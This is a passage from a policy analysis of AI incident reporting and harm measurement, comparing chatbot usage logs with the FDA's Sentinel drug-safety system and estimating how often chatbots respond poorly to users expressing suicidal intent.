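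Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), make the most detailed case here for a government system of AI incident reports. They argue that some risks appear only after release, when people use a model in ways its developers didn't expect. Companies see these failures first and have reasons to keep quiet about them, so regulators must guess at the risks or wait for a disaster. A reporting system would give regulators evidence without requiring them to predict every kind of harm.

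A review of 21 studies of American reporting systems recommends the same mix of mandatory and voluntary reports as the California report does. Reports would go to existing agencies where possible, such as the FDA for a failure in an AI medical device and the aviation authorities for one in aviation.

The most practical objection is the burden. Somebody has to read the reports, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyberattacks. They reply that preventing attacks probably saves far more, and that a company has to prepare a report only when something goes wrong.

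They also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This seems like a mistake, because the main reason to collect reports is to learn about failures that such tests miss.

Companies also have reason to object because a report could become evidence against them in court. Gailmard and colleagues propose protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and openly, unless they were willfully negligent or guilty of misconduct. They base this on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of dangerous mistakes. NASA runs it, so people don't have to report their mistakes to the aviation regulator, which could suspend their license. People who report also get some immunity from penalties, and researchers can read anonymized versions of the reports.

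Aviation's case for protecting those who report incidents applies better to people than to companies. A pilot who reports a near miss has a personal interest in safe skies and may lose her career if the regulator punishes her. The nearest equivalent in AI is an engineer who notices a dangerous failure at work. Protecting the company is more questionable, especially if the protection also makes it harder for an injured user to sue.

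Legal protection can help when people know about an incident but are afraid to report it. It doesn't help with the larger group of events in the 2012 hospital study, which staff didn't see as reportable. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system depends on people recognizing a reportable event. The inspector general's remedy in 2012 was to give hospitals a list of examples, but in 2025 the office was still asking federal agencies to agree on what counts as harm. An AI regulator could avoid some of this delay by publishing examples from the start, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusion for several days.

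The hardest objection to answer is that the report counts would mean very little. If one company has 50 reports and another has 10, the first may have a more dangerous model, more users or more honest staff. Gailmard and colleagues accept this and say regulators would also need to know how much people use each model and for what purposes.

But a few well-described reports can be enough to reveal a harm, even when nobody can calculate a rate from them. Gailmard and colleagues give the example of RADAR, a project in which academic researchers have investigated individual cases of suspected drug harm since 1998. It identified reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reporting had missed, and it led the FDA to change some drug labels.

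## Whose use of AI is missing from the logs, and how can a rate be calculated?

A rate of harm is the count of harms divided by the amount of use during which harm could have happened. Health insurers can supply the denominator because they know when each member's coverage starts and ends. AI companies know only when an account was active, which is a poorer guide to how long a person was exposed. Their published figures also leave out a lot of use, and their logs rarely show what happened to anyone after the conversation.

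### How insurance supplies a denominator

Epidemiologists measure exposure in person-time, the total time during which people were at risk and researchers could have seen the harm. Suppose one patient takes a drug for six months and then changes insurers. Another takes it for two years without a serious bleed. A third has a serious bleed after six months, and the analyst stops counting her time at that point. Together they contribute three person-years and one bleed.

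Months without a claim also count toward the denominator of a rate, as long as the member was enrolled. *Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* describes claims as a complete record of visits, hospital stays and pharmacy purchases during "well-defined periods of health plan enrollment". If an enrolled member has no claim for a bleed in March, she probably wasn't treated for one. But if she left the insurer in February, March is excluded because the insurer would have no record of her treatment that month.

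This works only for people with insurance and for care reported to their insurer. Uninsured people contribute no person-time. In the claims data, someone who pays a therapist privately looks the same as someone who never needed one, and someone who buys aspirin in a supermarket looks the same as someone who doesn't take it.

Claims data can split the history of a person who switches insurers. The FDA's Sentinel system holds 541.5 million patient identifiers from 2000 to 2025, far more than the US population. One reason, according to the Sentinel Initiative, is that a person who moves between health plans may get a new identifier each time. About 405 million of the identifiers have had both medical and drug coverage, for a total of 1.5 billion person-years, or an average of 3.7 years each. That is long enough to detect an allergic reaction but too short to detect a cancer that takes ten years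 to appear.

A missing group can be large. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for about 42% of American births. When Sentinel added Medicaid records, the number of deliveries it could link to the baby's records more than doubled, to 11.8 million, according to Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

### Why an AI account is a weaker unit

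An AI account has a start date but often no meaningful end date. If a user stops sending messages in May, she may have lost interest, opened a second account, moved to another company's chatbot or gone into hospital. The company can't tell which, so it doesn't know whether to keep counting her time when it calculates a rate.

It is also unclear how long exposure lasts. An analyst can use the number of tablets a pharmacy dispensed to estimate when a patient will run out. But a delusion that a chatbot encouraged could continue for weeks after the last message, and analysts have no agreed rule for whether to count those weeks in the denominator.

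Many people use more than one service. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information. Of that group, about 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% had used Google's Gemini. The two shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% of the group had used both. If one of these people showed signs of suicidal planning in both chatbots, adding the companies' totals would count her twice. If she showed them only in Gemini, OpenAI would count her as a user with no such signs.

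OpenAI's denominator, users active in a given week, also doesn't account for how much each person uses ChatGPT. Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who talks to ChatGPT for six hours every night. Two services could each have two flagged users among 1,000 weekly users, with each user spending one hour a week on the first service and five on the second. Both would have the same rate of flagged users, but the first would have five times as many flagged users per hour of use.

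### The use that company figures leave out

The best-documented gap is in Anthropic's research with Clio. Tamkin and colleagues excluded customers on the Team and Enterprise plans, customers who reach Claude through its API, and "zero retention" customers, whose conversations Anthropic doesn't keep. An API lets another company build Claude into its own product, so users of a companion app running on Claude could have thousands of conversations about suicide without any of them appearing in such a study.

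The study of nearly 250,000 Claude conversations by Shao and colleagues covered only the Free, Pro and Max plans. Before sharing the results, Anthropic also removed conversations that broke its usage policies, fewer than 5% of the sample. Removing them is reasonable in a study of how people work with AI, but not in one that measures serious harm. Companies' published rates of serious harm are often around a tenth of a percent, so removing even 1% of conversations could remove most of the harmful ones.

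When people run models on their own machines, the developer receives no logs, so no company can count those conversations. Someone who wants help with a crime, or who is ashamed of being suicidal, has a reason to prefer such a model. The missing conversations may therefore involve crime or suicidal thoughts more often than the recorded ones, though nobody has measured this.

Analysts can't safely apply rates from the users in their logs to the users who are missing. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude conversations with two public collections of chatbot conversations. Coding was common in all three, at 15% to 25%, but one collection had many requests for image-generation prompts and the other had many attempts to test what a model could or would do. Age differences between services' users add to the problem. Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and are popular with teenagers, had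 about 45 million monthly users in 2025, and OpenAI's figures don't cover them.

Researchers can ask users for their chat histories instead of asking the companies. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right of access under European privacy law to obtain their ChatGPT conversations, then donated them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) used ChatGPT and Gemini histories that people had sold through a data company. Researchers could also collect the histories from all of one person's accounts and ask when that person stopped using each one.

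But the samples are far too small to measure rare harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15% a week, 300 donors would include, on average, fewer than one person with signs of suicidal planning in a given week. The 1,252 donors that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited would include about two. Donations would be more useful for measuring how many people use several services, a figure needed anyway for company totals.

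### What happens after the conversation

A patient who takes a new drug and then has a stroke will usually have a claim for each. Deaths are harder to see, because someone who dies at home may just stop having claims. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA had four safety questions that it couldn't answer with Sentinel, partly because the system lacked causes of death. In 2024, Sentinel's Medicare and Medicaid data gained links to the National Death Index, which should help.

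A chatbot's log usually has no equivalent of the second claim. Suppose a woman writes that she plans to kill herself, ChatGPT gives her a hotline number, and she closes the app. The company can't tell from the log whether she called the hotline, attempted suicide, or was writing a story. If she comes back a week later for a recipe, the company learns little beyond the fact that she is alive.

To study outcomes, researchers would need to link accounts to hospital or death records, which would require users' consent and enough identifying information to match the records. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had names and contact details removed on each donor's device before upload. This protects donors well but makes it impossible to look them up later, so such a study would have to ask for identifying information from the start.

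### Estimating a rate from public figures

Besides searching the incident databases, Mengesha and colleagues tried to work out how often chatbots reply badly to Americans who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They had no access to any logs, so they combined published figures on chatbot use:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the months between with straight lines.
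2. About 18% of these users were American. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%, gave the number of Americans using any chatbot each week. It rose from 34 million to 243 million.
3. They assumed that 0.15% of these people had a relevant conversation each week, which is OpenAI's rate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That makes about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end.
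4. They assumed that 60% of the replies were undesired until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI released better models.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Share with an undesired response | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

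So the number of bad responses rose while the rate fell by nearly half. Someone who saw only the rising number would conclude that chatbots had become more dangerous. The researchers call this combination "mitigating", meaning that more people are exposed but each exposure does less harm.

### How well the estimate holds up

The 0.15% hardly affects the rate, because it is in both the numerator and the denominator. It looks like the weakest number, because OpenAI published it once, in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to two full years. If the true share had been 0.10% in 2024, there would have been about 2.7 million relevant conversations and 1.6 million bad responses that year, which is still 60%, but the number of bad responses would have risen by a factor of 2.5 instead of 1.7.

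The assumption that OpenAI's figures apply to every company matters more. Google had released no comparable figure for Gemini by May 2026. If ChatGPT improved as assumed but every other service stayed at 60%, the combined rate for 2025 would be about 43%, which is still an improvement, but a smaller one.

The conclusion depends mostly on the assumed rates of good replies. The rates for late 2025, 80% and 92%, are close to the 77% and 91% that two versions of GPT-5 scored on OpenAI's tests of self-harm conversations. OpenAI chose hard cases for those tests and said they don't represent ordinary traffic. If real conversations produced a tenth as many bad replies, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000 instead of 2.4 million and 4 million.

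The trend could still hold despite this problem if the tests exaggerate every model's failures by the same factor. OpenAI's data offer some support for that. A rise in the test score from 77% to 91% means about 61% fewer bad replies, and OpenAI estimated a similar fall, 65%, in real traffic. But the evidence is less favorable for the biggest assumed drop, which came earlier, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The estimate assumes that bad replies fell from 60% to 8%, a cut of 87%, whereas clinicians who compared GPT-4o with the October version of GPT-5 on hard cases found a cut of 52%. If the clinicians were right, 60% would have fallen only to about 29%. With the same user numbers, the rate for 2025 would be between 43% and 49%, depending on how the August version performed.

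OpenAI's standard is also stricter than the researchers' question implies. It counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guidelines as "undesired", so some of these replies may have been kind and sensible but left out a helpline number. The 4 million figure therefore doesn't measure how many people chatbots harmed.

Mengesha and colleagues simulated many combinations of errors in their data, allowing each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of about two and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5. This gave a 58.6% probability that the trend was mitigating, 31.6% that the data couldn't classify it, and 9.8% that it was escalating, with both exposure and the rate of harm going up. The team therefore considers improvement about six times as likely as deterioration.

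These percentages are probably less informative than they look, because the simulation varies harm and exposure independently even though the researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by a response rate. An error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out, but an error in the response rates would not. The rate probably fell in 2025, but public data aren't enough to determine by how much.

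The same paper has a firmer result for self-driving cars, where companies must report certain crashes to a federal regulator. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated miles driven rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The paper gives a 91% probability of "mitigating". The mileage is partly extrapolated, but miles are a good unit of exposure because a self-driving car can cause a crash only while it is on the road.

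### How Sentinel combines insurers' records

A single insurer may have too few patients to study a rare harm, and it may not want to hand its records to the government. Sentinel addresses both problems by running the same analysis on each partner's records where they are stored. The FDA explains that each partner, such as the insurer Aetna, keeps its own records and controls who can see them. The partner converts them into a common format, with separate tables for data such as enrollment, diagnoses and dispensed drugs. The Sentinel Operations Center writes one program, every partner runs it locally, and the center receives only results without direct identifiers.

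Sentinel currently receives new data on about 138.7 million people. According to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*, 123 drug studies since 2016 have contributed to the FDA's decisions or discussions.

One of these studies concerned self-harm. In July 2023 the FDA began to investigate reports of suicidal thoughts and behavior in patients taking GLP-1 drugs, the group that includes Ozempic and Wegovy. The reports couldn't show whether these patients harmed themselves more often than similar people, so the agency used Sentinel to compare new users of GLP-1 drugs with new users of other diabetes drugs. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives the adjusted rates:

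| Drug group | Intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs | 1.13 |
| SGLT-2 inhibitors | 1.22 |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.37 |

The comparison with SGLT-2 inhibitors covered 2.2 million people at ten data partners. The risk on a GLP-1 drug was 0.93 times the risk on an SGLT-2 inhibitor (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.08), so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate benefit to a small harm. In January 2026 the agency asked manufacturers to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts from three weight-loss drugs.

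Sentinel alone would have been weak evidence for that decision. Its comparison covered people with type 2 diabetes, while the three drugs with the warning are approved for weight loss, and claims don't record suicidal thoughts that never led to care. But FDA (2026) also combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with a total of 107,910 patients and found no increased risk either.

Sentinel couldn't answer eight safety questions about progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, a rare and often fatal brain infection that some drugs make more likely. A case-finding rule already existed, and 90% of the patients it flagged had the infection. The FDA still wanted either a chart review or a rule developed in people with multiple sclerosis, the patients it was concerned about. Even a very good rule can be inadequate when there are only a few cases and the agency needs to be sure about each one.

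### Could AI companies answer shared queries?

A similar query for AI companies might count the accounts active in a given week and those among them that showed explicit signs of suicidal planning, both by age group and model. An independent center would write the definition and supply the classifier. Each company would run it on its own logs and return the counts.

| Sentinel's table | Possible equivalent for AI | Main difficulty |
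|---|---|---|
| Enrollment | Weeks in which an account was active | No reliable end date |
| Demographics | Stated or estimated age | Users may lie about their age |
| Dispensed drugs | Model version and time spent | One person may use several services |
| Diagnoses | Label from a shared classifier | No doctor has examined the user |
| Medical visits | Usually nothing | Requires linkage to health records |

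Anthropic has already done part of this by using Clio to run the measures that Shao and colleagues designed. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* says the company may share such results with outsiders. The next step would be to run the same query at several companies, which none of these studies did.

The EU's AI Act and its code of practice already require some providers to monitor their systems after release. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither prescribes a method of analysis, so a shared query could become that method.

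The main technical objection is that insurers already used the same billing codes, while AI companies have no common labels. A shared classifier would solve part of this problem, but it could be more accurate on one company's conversations than on another's, so each company would need human readers to check a sample. Companies might also refuse to run a rival's model on their users' conversations. If so, the center could supply one with downloadable weights. A shared classifier wouldn't eliminate duplicate users, but Sentinel doesn't eliminate duplicate patients either, and its studies are still useful.

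A shared query could return only counts, which are easier to keep private than Clio's written summaries. Tamkin and colleagues explain that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to Clio because it produces rich text. A very small count can still reveal something about a person, such as one flagged 14-year-old in a small country. The usual remedy is to suppress small counts, but this could hide a rare harm completely, because all of its counts may be small. The center could combine several weeks or countries first, but it would then notice problems later. Zero-retention customers would need a different arrangement, such as counting during the conversation and keeping only the total.

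The commercial objection seems the hardest to answer. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages companies from releasing usage data, because rivals could use the data to learn about their customers. Pooling hides each insurer's count fairly well when ten take part, but few companies run popular chatbots. If only two answered a query, each could subtract its own count from the total and learn the other's. The center could publish a pooled percentage instead, but then the public wouldn't learn which chatbot had the higher rate.

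Unlike Sentinel's insurers, an AI company would be helping to investigate its own product. It might join voluntarily if its competitors did, but it could decline if it expected a bad result. Congress ordered the FDA in 2007 to set up the system that became Sentinel, and a version for AI would probably need similar legal backing, along with audits of the companies' answers.

If companies did take part, a shared query could show how often users express suicidal intent and whether the rate differs between services or changes after a model update. It couldn't show whether chatbots cause suicide, because the companies would have no record of who was later hurt. It would also miss everyone who runs a model at home.

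Another approach from drug safety is to start with the people who were harmed. Medullary thyroid cancer, another concern with GLP-1 drugs, is very rare. The FDA cites a rate of 0.2 cases per 100,000 person-years, or about two per million. The European Medicines Agency's catalog entry *Medullary Thyroid Carcinoma Surveillance Study* (2022) describes an American registry that looks for adults who have the cancer and records whether they took these drugs.

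Hospitals could ask patients treated for self-harm which chatbots they had used and for how long, including any they ran on their own computers. Researchers would have to ask comparable patients without self-harm the same questions, because many people use chatbots. If a patient had died, they would have to ask the family, who may not know.
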